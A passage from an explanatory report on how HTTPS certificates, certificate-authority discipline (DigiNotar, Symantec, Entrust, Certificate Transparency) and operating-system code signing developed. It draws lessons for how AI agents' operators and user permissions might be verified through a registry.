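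The number of sites without HTTPS fell by only 14% in the 13 months to February 2017, although free certificates were available throughout. It fell by 38% in the next 11 months, after Chrome had begun to label pages that had password or card fields. Free certificates alone therefore seem to have been a weak incentive for popular sites. The labels may have caused the faster decline, but ACME software was also improving and more hosts were adopting it, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

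Among long-lived popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, 75% had previously had a certificate from another authority, so the table also doesn't show that 30,000 popular sites owed their encryption to it. Let's Encrypt contributed more to small sites, and most of the sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS. Of the sites with HTTPS, it served 5% of the top 1,000, 20% of the top 100,000 and 35% of the top million.

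Small sites get few visits, so Let's Encrypt's certificates secured only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox in September 2019. That is a small share of web traffic, but it is large compared with the traffic that remained unencrypted, which by then was as low as 5% of page loads on some versions of Chrome. If these sites had stayed on HTTP, people would have seen "Not secure" labels noticeably more often, and a harsher warning would have been harder to justify. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt in the rise of HTTPS but not all the credit, which fits these figures.

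### Larger volumes and shorter lifetimes

Let's Encrypt now serves more than 750 million websites, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026). By late 2025 it was often issuing ten million certificates a day. ISRG attributes the service's current growth mainly to the growth of the web.

Most Let's Encrypt certificates last 90 days. The organization's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that this was short enough to push site owners to automate renewal but long enough for those who still had to renew by hand. In January 2019, 2.2% of the popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

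Industry-wide limits will now shorten certificate lifetimes. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) sets the default at 64 days from 10 February 2027 and 45 days from 16 February 2028. Anyone can already choose a six-day certificate. A shorter lifetime limits the damage from a stolen key, because the certificate soon expires even if nobody revokes it.

Let's Encrypt advises renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life. Software that renews every 60 days, regardless of the certificate's lifetime, has worked so far. With a 64-day certificate it would have four days to spare, and with a 45-day certificate the site would be without a valid one for 15 days out of every 60. Owners who renew 45-day certificates by hand would have to do so at least eight times a year. As lifetimes fall, sites increasingly need automation to have HTTPS at all.

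### Dependence on one non-profit

Let's Encrypt issues 54.5% of all web certificates, according to *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare data. The next largest authority, Google Trust Services, issues 13.5%. Counting certificates overstates the gap, because a site that renews every 60 days uses six certificates a year, while another might use one or two. Even so, hundreds of millions of sites rely on a single organisation funded by donations.

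If Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates tomorrow, existing sites would keep working at first. Sites due to renew their 90-day certificates would have about 30 days left. With 45-day certificates they will have about 15 days, and with six-day certificates about two. Shorter lifetimes limit the harm from stolen keys, but they also leave less time to recover from a long failure at the authority.

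Site owners can switch from Let's Encrypt to another certificate authority. ACME is an open standard, other authorities also issue free certificates, and a large host can switch all its customers at once. The owners most at risk are those who have forgotten that they use Let's Encrypt, which is easy to do when automation works well. It is uncertain whether other authorities could handle several million extra requests a day at short notice.

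Dependence on Let's Encrypt also carries legal risk. ISRG is an American organisation bound by US sanctions, so it refuses people and entities on a Treasury blacklist and limits the service it provides to some governments. In 2019 nearly all the certified names under Iran's .ir domain, about 792,000, used Let's Encrypt, one of the few authorities that would issue certificates for them. A change in US policy could have cut many of those sites off from HTTPS, and browsers would then have shown visitors warnings about a problem the sites' owners could not fix.

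Events in December 2026 show both the advantage and the risk of having one large issuer. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Torpey (2026) reports in *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* that the companies have not named the affected algorithms. US agencies see no immediate and widespread threat.

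A day later, Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) announced that it would speed up its work on quantum-resistant certificates and aim for general release in early February 2027. Once it releases them, much of the web can switch without buying anything. The date also depends on browser makers and their root programs, and ACME programs need updates. Portnoy and Warren's *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (2026) describes the work to get Certbot ready to protect nearly 50 million domains. If Let's Encrypt is late, most of those who depend on it will be late too. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is contributing more than €1 million to the project through 2027, adding some public money to a budget that has come mostly from companies.

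### What an AI agent could get in the same way

A requirement can spread to nearly everyone when proving compliance is free, automatic and open to anyone. If any of these conditions is missing, enforcement tends to stop or to penalize people who cannot comply. Chrome's new default warning, for example, excludes home routers and other private addresses, which no authority can certify.

This model fits the first of the railway's four questions about Dana's assistant well, the one about its operator. A company that controls assistant.example could prove it by placing a file there, and then sign the assistant's requests with a key tied to that name. A hobbyist could do the same for free. Barnes and colleagues designed ACME so that others could extend it to new kinds of identifier, as long as someone defines a way to test whether an applicant controls each one. Let's Encrypt already issues certificates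 for numerical internet addresses as well as domain names.

An operator could not simply reuse its website's certificate, though, because an agent connects to other companies' servers as a client. iThome's *Let's Encrypt*, a Taiwanese news page, reported in December 2025 that new certificates would stop supporting that use in stages from 2026. The operator would need a separate key or certificate. Even then, the railway would learn only that assistant.example had sent the request. A dishonest operator could prove that as easily as a phishing site can prove that it controls its domain.

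ACME works because an authority can check over the internet, without asking a person, that someone controls a domain. The authority has no comparable way to find out that Dana wants one ticket to Boston for at most $100. Once she has approved the purchase, software could record the limit in a standard form, sign it, deliver it and cancel it on request, all for free, but the approval still takes her attention. The railway also has to check at the moment of sale whether a $94 fare falls within the limit, because that offer may not exist when she gives permission.

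Automatic renewal was very useful for certificates, but it would be harmful for the assistant's permissions. Each time a site renews its certificate, the authority checks again whether the applicant controls the domain. If the assistant could renew Dana's permission without asking her, the expiry date would no longer limit how long the permission lasts.

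## How browsers punish certificate authorities that break the rules

Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any domain. A careless or hacked authority can therefore help an attacker impersonate a bank that has never been the authority's customer. Browser and operating system makers discipline an authority by threatening to drop it from their root programs, which would cause visitors to its customers' sites to see warnings.

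### Root programs and the CA/Browser Forum

An authority applies to each root program separately. It must pass regular outside audits and, once admitted, publicly report its own mistakes. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) says that Google keeps an authority only if the authority's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of continuing to trust it. This test is close to the enforcer's condition applied to a single company, and it leaves Google a lot of room for judgement.

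The programs share a set of minimum rules, the Baseline Requirements. These cover how an authority checks that an applicant controls a domain, how long a certificate may last and when the authority must revoke one, in some cases within 24 hours. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of authorities and software makers, writes the rules. A change needs two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by software makers, so in principle the authorities can block any change.

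A root program can add stricter rules of its own, and a single large browser can ruin an authority. Site owners want certificates that work everywhere. If a browser used by 18% of visitors rejects an authority, the authority's customers will switch to a rival whose certificates cost the same or nothing rather than lose 18% of their traffic. The authority could therefore lose nearly all its business even though the browser's share, s in the adopter's condition, is small.

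### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served ordinary websites and many government services. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack on it for the security firm Fox-IT. An intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, but it missed one for google.com. Attackers used that certificate to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

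DigiNotar kept the breach secret. It became public in late August, after someone in Iran saw a warning while logging in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011).

The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates, but the intruder had controlled all eight issuing servers and tampered with their logs. Nobody could compile a complete blocklist, so browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had signed. In Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Johnathan Nightingale, who ran Firefox engineering, also gave DigiNotar's failure to disclose the breach and the use of the certificates in real attacks as reasons for the removal. Attackers had also breached another authority, Comodo, that year, but it reported the problem at once and browsers continued to trust it. This difference in treatment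 gave authorities a reason to report breaches early.

Site owners got almost no notice. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued under a Dutch government program, because the government's security team considered them safe. Within days the government withdrew that assessment and Mozilla ended the exemption. Microsoft delayed its block in the Netherlands by a week, at the government's request, so officials could replace certificates (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). In the meantime, the government in effect told its 17 million citizens to go back to pen and paper, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy that September.

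A reader of Mozilla's announcement, Ken Dawber, objected that one organisation had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" and harmed innocent customers. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. This reply is less convincing because all the large browser makers acted together. But an unknown number of rogue certificates were in use, and waiting for an outside hearing would have left users exposed.

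### How Certificate Transparency works

It took seven weeks to discover the google.com certificate, partly because no public record of it existed. Google engineers responded to such failures with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose specification appeared in 2013. Suppose that an authority wants to issue a certificate for example.org:

1. The authority sends a near-final version of the certificate to several logs run by different organisations.
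2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a set time, typically a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate and gives it to the site.
4. A visitor's browser checks that the certificate carries enough timestamps from logs it recognises. If not, it shows an error.
5. The owner of example.org, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates that the owner did not request.

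The logs are append-only, so their operators can add entries but cannot quietly change or delete them. The log software computes a hash of each certificate, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The operator signs and publishes that final hash. Altering an old entry would change the final hash, and anyone who had saved the earlier one could prove the tampering. The operator can also prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one by supplying only about 30 hashes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves roughly one.

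An authority could ignore the logs if browsers accepted unlogged certificates, so browsers began requiring logging in stages. Chrome required it in 2015 for certificates that carried special company indicators, and then for all certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed later in 2018, and Firefox in 2025.

Logging let outsiders find an authority's mistakes without its cooperation or a victim's forum post. It doesn't prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and somebody still has to look for it. Google watches the logs for certificates issued for its own domains, but a small shop may not.

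### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

Symantec had bought several of the oldest authorities and was one of the largest issuers. In 2015, Google found unrequested certificates for its own domains in the logs. Symantec had issued them as tests. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, well before it required this of other authorities.

According to *The start of the end for Symantec cert trust on Google's Chrome* (Kiledjian, 2017), the researcher Andrew Ayer reported another 108 improperly issued certificates in January 2017. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. By March, Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates, issued over several years, were affected. Symantec maintained that only 127 were faulty.

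Google could not remove Symantec overnight, the way browser makers had removed DigiNotar. In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates, and its certificates still accounted for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox made. Google's developers warned that a sudden ban would show users so many errors that they would learn to ignore warnings. Users would also tend to blame the browser if only one imposed the ban.

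Google first proposed lowering the maximum age of Symantec certificates over six Chrome releases, from 33 months to nine. Web developers found the dates hard to work out, and one pointed out that the plan was gradual only for the web as a whole. Any single site would simply break one day. The final plan, in Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), had three cut-offs:

| Date | Symantec certificates that lost Chrome's trust |
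|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | New ones from Symantec's old systems |
| April 2018 (Chrome 66) | Those issued before June 2016 |
| October 2018 (Chrome 70) | All others from the old systems |

Browsers began by distrusting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 because these posed the greatest risk. They also predated the logging requirement, so outsiders could not easily check them. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which offered site owners free replacement certificates.

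Even so, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still used certificates that browsers were about to reject in July 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. In October the figure was still well over 1%, or more than 10,000 sites, and Mozilla delayed the last step by one Firefox release (*Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, 2018). The phased removal reduced breakage to a level that browser makers could accept, but it took about 19 months from the first proposal and left users exposed to doubtful certificates in the meantime.

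Some site owners resented bearing the consequences of Symantec's failures. One wrote in Google's discussion that they had already lost cheap certificates when browsers removed StartCom, which had once given them away. The final plan also raised a question of fairness, because it spared a few independently run authorities that depended on Symantec's roots, including one that belonged to Google. Google justified this by saying they were operated and audited separately.

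### Entrust, 2024

Google announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest authorities. It cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, rather than a break-in. Earlier in 2024, for example, Entrust had left a required link out of thousands of certificates and then delayed revoking them to spare its customers disruption. An attacker could not have exploited the missing link, but an authority that is late to revoke certificates with harmless errors may be equally slow to revoke dangerous ones.

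Chrome's cut-off came on 12 November, four and a half months after the announcement. Chrome kept accepting Entrust certificates with signed timestamps from 11 November or earlier until they expired. Apple and Mozilla set similar cut-offs later that month, according to DigiCert. Companies could keep trusting Entrust on their own computers.

This method breaks very little. No existing site fails on the cut-off date, and each owner only has to switch authorities at the next renewal, which was due within 398 days anyway. The method relies on the logs' timestamps, which somebody else signs and the authority can't forge, because an authority can write a false issue date into its own certificates. Authorities had done so to get around earlier deadlines, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019).

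When a browser rejects only an authority's new certificates, its users still rely on an authority the browser maker no longer trusts. That was tolerable for Entrust, which had a poor record but showed no sign of an attack. The same approach would have been useless against DigiNotar, because its existing certificates were the danger.

### The 47-day limit

Browser makers have also used the threat of removal to change the rules for authorities that behave well. They have long wanted certificates to expire sooner. The votes in the CA/Browser Forum went as follows:

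| Year | Proposed maximum lifetime | Authorities for and against | Browser side for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About a year | 1 and 24 | 2 and 2 | Failed |
| 2019 | About a year | 11 and 20 | 7 and 0 | Failed |
| 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25 and 0 | 4 and 0 | Passed |

After the authorities won the second vote, Apple acted alone. In February 2020 it announced that its products would reject certificates issued in September 2020 or later if they lasted more than 398 days. Safari had only about 18% of the browser market, and Helme's survey of popular sites with certificates, in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, found that a quarter had certificates longer than that. Coclin (2020), in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, explained to other Forum members that Apple would also treat issuing a certificate that exceeded the limit as a violation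 that could lead to an authority's removal from the root program.

Apple proposed the 2025 ballot too, with support from Google, Mozilla and the authority Sectigo. At least six authorities that had voted no in 2019 now voted yes, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign. They had learned that a no vote would not necessarily stop the change, and in 2023 Google had announced its own plan for a 90-day limit. Pressure was one reason, but automation had also spread since 2019, and Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives much of the credit to a long consultation that led Apple to move the dates back.

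Apple argues in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) that a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued and becomes less reliable with age, for example when a domain changes hands. Authorities can revoke an outdated certificate, but they often do so late, and browsers cannot always get the latest status. An expiry date works even if the authority is late or the browser cannot check. Replacing certificates often also makes it easier to abandon weak cryptography quickly.

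Five authorities abstained, and four gave reasons. IdenTrust saw little benefit in the change for certificates that also name a company, which involve more manual checks. Japan Registry Services doubted that everyone could meet the timetable. SECOM said it could not justify the cost to customers of going to 47 days instead of 90. TWCA, a Taiwanese authority, wrote that nobody had shown how much risk would remain at 100 days, and feared that sites unable to automate would go back to HTTP.

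TWCA's first point is somewhat persuasive. Cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 100 shortens the longest time a stolen key stays useful by 298 days. Cutting it further to 47 removes only another 53 days but roughly doubles the number of renewals, which mainly burdens owners who still renew by hand. The fear that sites will return to HTTP is less justified now than in 2025, because Chrome now also asks for permission before opening HTTP pages.

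The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029. Large authorities are moving early. DigiCert has capped its certificates at 199 days since February 2026 and will lower the cap to 99 on 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt expects its last 90-day certificate to expire on 11 May 2027, according to *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), and its certificate lifetimes will drop below the 47-day limit a year before the deadline.

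### The European Union's challenge

Certificate authorities have little defence against browser makers, but governments can legislate. EU law recognises "qualified" website certificates, which name the person or company behind a site and come from authorities under national supervision. Browsers largely ignored them. In 2021, the European Commission proposed revising eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity, to require browsers to recognise these certificates and show users the name inside. The text that negotiators agreed in 2023 also barred browser makers from adding their own mandatory security requirements.

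Hundreds of security researchers objected, as did Mozilla and other companies. They feared that a member state could approve an authority and have it issue certificates for intercepting people's traffic, and that browser makers would be unable to remove it. Supporters of the proposal wanted people to know who runs a website, and did not think a few mostly American companies should decide which European authorities deserve trust.

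The regulation took effect in May 2024. It keeps the duty to recognise the certificates and display the name, but its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections and check domains. This gives them grounds to show the name without relying on the same certificate authority for encryption. They may also act against particular certificates when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach, but they must notify the public authorities. A national supervisor can investigate and ask them to reverse the action.

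DigiNotar's history supports the researchers' argument. The company was accredited to issue qualified certificates for electronic signatures, and the Dutch government's assurance about its other certificates lasted only days. But the case also explains why governments want a say, since decisions by foreign software companies nearly took most of the Dutch government's websites offline.

### What a registry of AI agents would need

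If railways and other services relied on a shared registry of approved agent operators, one bad entry could harm every service that trusted the registry, so it would need something like the root programs' discipline.

Public logs would be the easiest part to copy. The registry could log every approval and every change of an operator's signing key, and services could reject any key without a signed timestamp. The company behind assistant.example would then notice if someone else registered a key in its name. The logs would show much less about how its agents behave, because Dana's permission to spend $100 on a ticket and the record of what her assistant bought are private, unlike a certificate. The registry would hear of misconduct only if users and services reported it, so it would also need a way to check whether their complaints were true.

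Delisting an operator works only if services then refuse its agents. A handful of browser makers can remove a certificate authority for billions of people with a software update, but thousands of websites would each have to check the registry. A railway that kept accepting a delisted assistant might win customers from railways that refused it.

A large operator of AI agents would be harder to remove than Symantec was. Symantec's customers could get an equivalent certificate free, and their visitors would notice nothing. People who depend on a popular assistant would have to move their settings, accounts and habits to another one. Services could make this less disruptive with a cut-off like Entrust's, refusing permissions signed after a certain date and letting older ones expire, provided that the permissions were short-lived and someone other than the operator supplied the timestamps. If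 an operator's keys had been stolen, services would have to cut it off at once and accept the disruption.

The threat would also have to be believable when the registry's managers compete with the operator or depend on its fees. Google has a similar conflict of interest because it runs both a root program and a large certificate authority. Site owners and authorities can compare Google's decisions with those of Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, which decide separately whom to trust, but no one could make such a comparison if agents had only one registry.

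## How operating systems came to require signed software

Windows and macOS check a downloaded program before running it, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Users determined to run a program that fails the checks can still do so on both systems. Signing a program costs more than getting a web certificate. The rules are strictest for drivers, because they can do the most damage and Microsoft can measure their use.

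### What a signature on a program proves

People often take "signed" to mean "safe", but an operating system can ask for three different proofs:

- **A known publisher.** A certificate names a person or company whose identity somebody has checked.
- **An unaltered file.** The file's hash still matches the one the publisher signed.
- **A checked file.** Somebody other than the publisher has looked for malware in it.

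A criminal with a registered company can supply a known name and an unaltered file for a program that steals passwords, while a careful volunteer may have no company and supply neither. The table shows what each system requires by default.

| | Known publisher | Unaltered file | Checked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Windows program | Optional | Optional | Not required, but a record of clean downloads removes warnings |
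| New Windows driver | Microsoft vets the company | Microsoft signs the driver | Malware scan and compatibility tests |
| Mac program from outside the App Store | Certificate from Apple | The developer signs the program | Automated scan by Apple |

### Opening a downloaded program on Windows

Suppose a developer, Mira, has written a photo organiser. To sign it, she uses Authenticode, Microsoft's standard for signing Windows programs, with a certificate from a commercial authority. Her signing tool hashes the program, signs the hash and attaches the signature and certificate to the file. She can also have a timestamping authority certify when she signed, so that the signature stays valid after her certificate expires and people can still install an old release.

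When someone downloads the program and opens it, the checks usually run in this order:

1. **Origin.** The browser has labelled the file as a download. Windows relies on this label. In tests for *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras found that a badly signed program copied from a USB stick triggered no warning unless it asked for administrator rights.
2. **Reputation.** SmartScreen, a Microsoft service, looks up the publisher's certificate and the hash of this particular file.
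3. **Warning.** If neither has a good enough record, Windows warns the user. The warning names the publisher if the file has a valid signature. If it has none, the user must choose "Run anyway" to continue.
4. **Administrator rights.** If the program asks for control over the whole computer, a separate prompt names the publisher or says that it is unknown.

A signature alone therefore does not prevent a warning. Microsoft gives no exact threshold for a good reputation, but says that a new file may need several weeks and hundreds of clean installs. A signed program's reputation can carry over to the next version through the certificate. An unsigned program must build its reputation again after every update, so if Mira released an unsigned version each month, most of her users might always see the warning.

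SmartScreen began in Internet Explorer, and Microsoft extended it to all of Windows with Windows 8 in 2012. From about 2013 to 2019, publishers could skip the wait to build a reputation by buying an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which certificate authorities issue after checking the applicant more thoroughly. According to text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), every certificate now has to build its own reputation.

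SmartScreen checks only the file that the user opens, though that file may load others. Smart App Control, a stricter feature of Windows 11, checks all the code that a program loads and blocks unsigned files unless they have a good reputation.

### Opening a downloaded program on a Mac

Apple issues the certificates for Mac software itself. Mira would join its developer program, get a Developer ID certificate and sign her program with it. She would then upload the program for notarization, an automated scan for known malware. Apple introduced notarization in 2018 and required it by default starting with macOS 10.15 in 2019.

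When a user first opens a downloaded program, macOS's Gatekeeper feature checks that it comes from an identified developer, that nobody has altered it and that Apple has notarized it. Gatekeeper also checks online whether the program is known malware or the developer's certificate has been revoked. If the program passes, the user still has to confirm that they want to open it. Another feature, XProtect, tries to remove malware that runs despite these checks.

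Signing and notarization are separate steps. Mira's signature shows that the program is the one she built. Anyone who distributes the program, not only Mira, can request notarization, which shows that Apple has received a copy and found no malware it recognises. Neither step shows that the program does what Mira says it does.

A user can override Gatekeeper, but Apple has made this harder. Until macOS Sequoia in 2024, a user could Control-click a program to get an option to open it. Now the user has to try to open the program, go to the Privacy & Security settings, click "Open Anyway" and confirm. The Mac saves the exception, so the user does this only once for each program.

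Apple added the extra steps because fraudsters were talking people through the old ones. Snell (2026) reports in *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature* that most of them then switched to asking victims to paste commands into Terminal, the Mac's command line. Apple responded in macOS 26.4 by blocking certain pasted text with a warning, though it is more lenient on computers with developer tools installed. Snell's account draws on a conversation with Apple's security team and gives no figures, so it is unclear whether fewer people are now deceived or the fraud has mostly changed form.

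In 2018 an Apple security representative promised that the company would always let Mac users run any code they wanted. Snell thinks Apple has kept this promise. But if few of a program's users are technically confident, the program may lose nearly as many of them to an override with this many steps as it would to a ban.

### Why drivers came first

A driver lets the operating system work with a device such as a printer or a graphics card. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the system, where malicious code can switch off other defences. Microsoft therefore set stricter rules for drivers than for ordinary programs, starting with Windows Vista. From 2016 it required an EV certificate for new kernel drivers.

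In the early Windows system, commercial authorities issued the certificates and driver makers kept their own private keys. Waxman (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Advancing Windows driver security*, says that the authorities checked applicants to varying degrees, nobody vouched for the security of the code, and the arrangement led to abuse and stolen keys. Microsoft ended this program in 2021, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers signed under it.

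New drivers now go through Microsoft's certification program. The driver maker registers with an EV certificate and submits test results. Microsoft then scans the driver for malware and signs it with its own key, so the driver maker no longer has a key that could sign a driver for everyone's computer.

In April 2026 Microsoft began withdrawing trust from the old drivers. It used two years of data on which drivers computers load to list reputable old ones that Windows would still accept. On each computer, Windows first runs in an evaluation mode, recording the drivers it would have blocked but letting them run. A Windows 11 computer begins to block them only after 100 hours of use and three restarts without a violation, and any violation resets the count.

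Browser makers had to wait until warnings would be rare across all their users, but Microsoft can apply that condition to each computer separately and enforce its rule immediately where it would break nothing. However, a computer that keeps loading an unapproved driver stays in evaluation mode and goes unprotected. The published rules make no exception for malicious drivers, so loading one would presumably reset the count too.

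Once blocking begins, a user cannot exempt individual drivers. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains how to remove the policy, which involves turning off a startup protection, deleting system files and restarting. Companies that control the startup keys on their own computers can approve private drivers.

Microsoft wants to extend the requirement to ordinary programs. In February 2026 it announced that Windows would move towards running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default, while letting users make exceptions for particular apps. In November, Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) described a version that requires signed drivers but not signed apps. This version is available as a preview, and Microsoft plans to release it generally in 2027.

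### How malware gets valid signatures

Kim and colleagues began with about 154,000 signed files from antivirus records. To be sure the files were malware, they kept only the 325 that at least 20 antivirus engines flagged as malicious. Of these, 189 had correct signatures, made with a total of 111 certificates. The researchers judged that 72 of the certificates had probably been compromised, for example through a stolen key, and that certificate authorities had issued another 27 to people impersonating real companies. They reached eight of the affected publishers, five of which had not known about the abuse.

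The other 136 files had malformed signatures, most of them apparently copied from another program. Windows detects that a copied signature does not match the file. But when Kim and colleagues added copied signatures to known malware, 34 antivirus products missed at least one sample they had previously caught. Those products treated a file as safer because it had a signature, without properly checking the signature.

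Criminals also buy certificates. In *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák, Kwon and colleagues studied four underground sellers and found that by 2017 malware authors relied mainly on bought certificates. Demand came increasingly from people who wanted to get past SmartScreen. Its rule favoring expensive certificates had made them more valuable to criminals as well as to honest publishers.

For *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, the largest study of code signing abuse, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million signed Windows files that at least three antivirus engines had flagged. About 1.9 million were unwanted software, such as adware, and 1.3 million were malware. Most of the malware had invalid signatures, but 228,206 files were signed with certificates from public authorities. When the researchers wrote, 91,346 malware files still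 passed Microsoft's signature check, although SmartScreen or an antivirus program might have stopped them.

On average, 51 days passed between the signing of a malicious file and its first detection on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines. The average was 66 days for files signed with stolen keys, 39 days for files signed with certificates that criminals had obtained in an invented name, and 25 days for those signed with certificates obtained in a real company's name. Stolen keys may stay useful for longer because abuse is harder to notice when a certificate also signs legitimate software, as 78% of the affected certificates continued to do.

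These studies show how criminals abuse certificates, but not how much malware the signing rules prevent. In Kim and colleagues' older data, only about one in 67 files that a leading antivirus program detected had a signature. Criminals may find signatures hard to get, or they may rarely need them because Windows runs unsigned programs. All three studies concern Windows, so they provide little evidence about whether Apple's single issuer and compulsory scan work better.

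### Hardware keys, revocation and shorter lifetimes

Since June 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep their signing keys in certified hardware, either a device they own or a cloud service. The hardware signs files without releasing the key, so a thief cannot copy the key from a hacked laptop. An intruder who controls the publisher's computer may still be able to use the hardware to sign malware.

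Hardware also doesn't stop an applicant from getting a certificate under a false identity. Zhao and colleagues could identify the method of abuse for only 536 of the 11,797 certificates that had signed malware. Of these 536, 238 involved a stolen key or access to the publisher's signing system, and 298 involved a stolen or invented identity. In November 2026, Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* described malware signed with a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice.

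Attackers can also target certificate authorities. In *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, Antipov (2026) reported that hackers got into DigiCert's systems through its customer support channel, in a case involving 75 stolen signatures.

Revocation is meant to limit the damage, but timestamps make revoking a certificate harder than on the web. Suppose someone steals Mira's key on 1 March and signs malware with it on 10 March, while Mira keeps signing honest updates. If the authority dates the revocation to 1 March, the malware fails and her earlier releases keep working. If it mistakenly picks 1 April, the malware's signature stays valid. If it revokes the certificate from its first day, every program she signed with it fails.

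Certificate authorities often date revocations too late or do not revoke at all. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had revoked 17.6% of the certificates used to sign malware, and that 24% of the revoked certificates they could check had a date too late to cover all the malware. Kim and colleagues found a higher revocation rate, 24.3%, in a much smaller sample. The two studies defined malware differently, so the figures don't prove that the rate fell, but they show no sign of improvement. Authorities now give reasons for revocation more often, and they revoke recent certificates more often than old ones.

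In some cases revocation is no longer possible. A certificate authority has to sign its list of revoked certificates, and Windows requires the signature to come from the same key that issued them. Once the issuing certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that key. If it does, nobody can revoke the certificates the key issued, but timestamped programs signed with them remain valid. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and found that 39% of the abused, unrevoked certificates met the conditions.

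Shorter certificate lifetimes help less with signed software than they do on the web. In March 2026 the maximum lifetime of a code-signing certificate fell from 39 months to 460 days. This limits how long a thief can sign new malware, but timestamped files keep working after the certificate expires. The change will hardly affect people who get certificates under false names, because 84% of the certificates that Zhao and colleagues traced to such applicants already lasted only about a year. Making these applicants reapply more often does little to stop them if the certificate authority cannot recognise them. After Sectigo revoked two of one abuser's certificates, it issued the same abuser 16 more under false identities.

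### What signing costs a small developer

Zhao and colleagues quote $539 for a one-year DigiCert certificate that names a verified organisation. Microsoft's Artifact Signing service costs about $10 a month and keeps the key in the cloud, so the developer needs no hardware to store it. Apple charges $99 a year for its developer program, which includes Developer ID certificates and notarization. With Microsoft's service, Mira would pay about $219 a year to sign her program for both Windows and macOS.

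A company would hardly notice that sum, but if Mira gives her program away, she, like the choir with its website, has no sales to protect. She may reasonably leave the program unsigned, and her users then become more used to ignoring warnings.

High prices do not seem to keep criminals out. Zhao and colleagues compared the ten authorities with the largest market shares and found no significant link between their prices and how many of their certificates criminals abused. The sample is small, but the result matches what one would expect from web certificates, where one successful fraud could cover the fee.

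Sigstore, a project hosted by the Linux Foundation, gives open-source developers a free alternative. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts ten minutes, the developer's software signs the file, and a public log records the signature. The software then discards the signing key, so the developer doesn't have to store it or protect it from theft. Anyone can check later that a particular account signed the file while the certificate was valid.

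Sigstore works well for shared code libraries, because programmers' tools can check that a release came from the expected account. It does not help Mira with ordinary users, since neither SmartScreen nor Gatekeeper accepts its certificates as proof of a publisher. For Windows, the SignPath Foundation signs qualifying open-source programs for free, but users see the foundation's name as the publisher. Mira could also publish through the Microsoft Store, where Microsoft signs the program and users see no SmartScreen warning.

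### Why signing did not follow the web

Web certificates became free once software could prove control of a domain without human help. No similar test exists for a company's identity, so a certificate authority has to consult business registers and other records. The quality of these records varies between countries, and Zhao and colleagues found signs that abusers exploit the weaker records.

The name in a certificate also protects users less when they install a program than when they visit a website. A browser compares the certificate with the address the user asked for and automatically rejects a mismatch. Windows has no expected name to check a program's certificate against. If Mira's photo organiser arrives with a valid signature from a chiropractor, only the user can notice that something is wrong.

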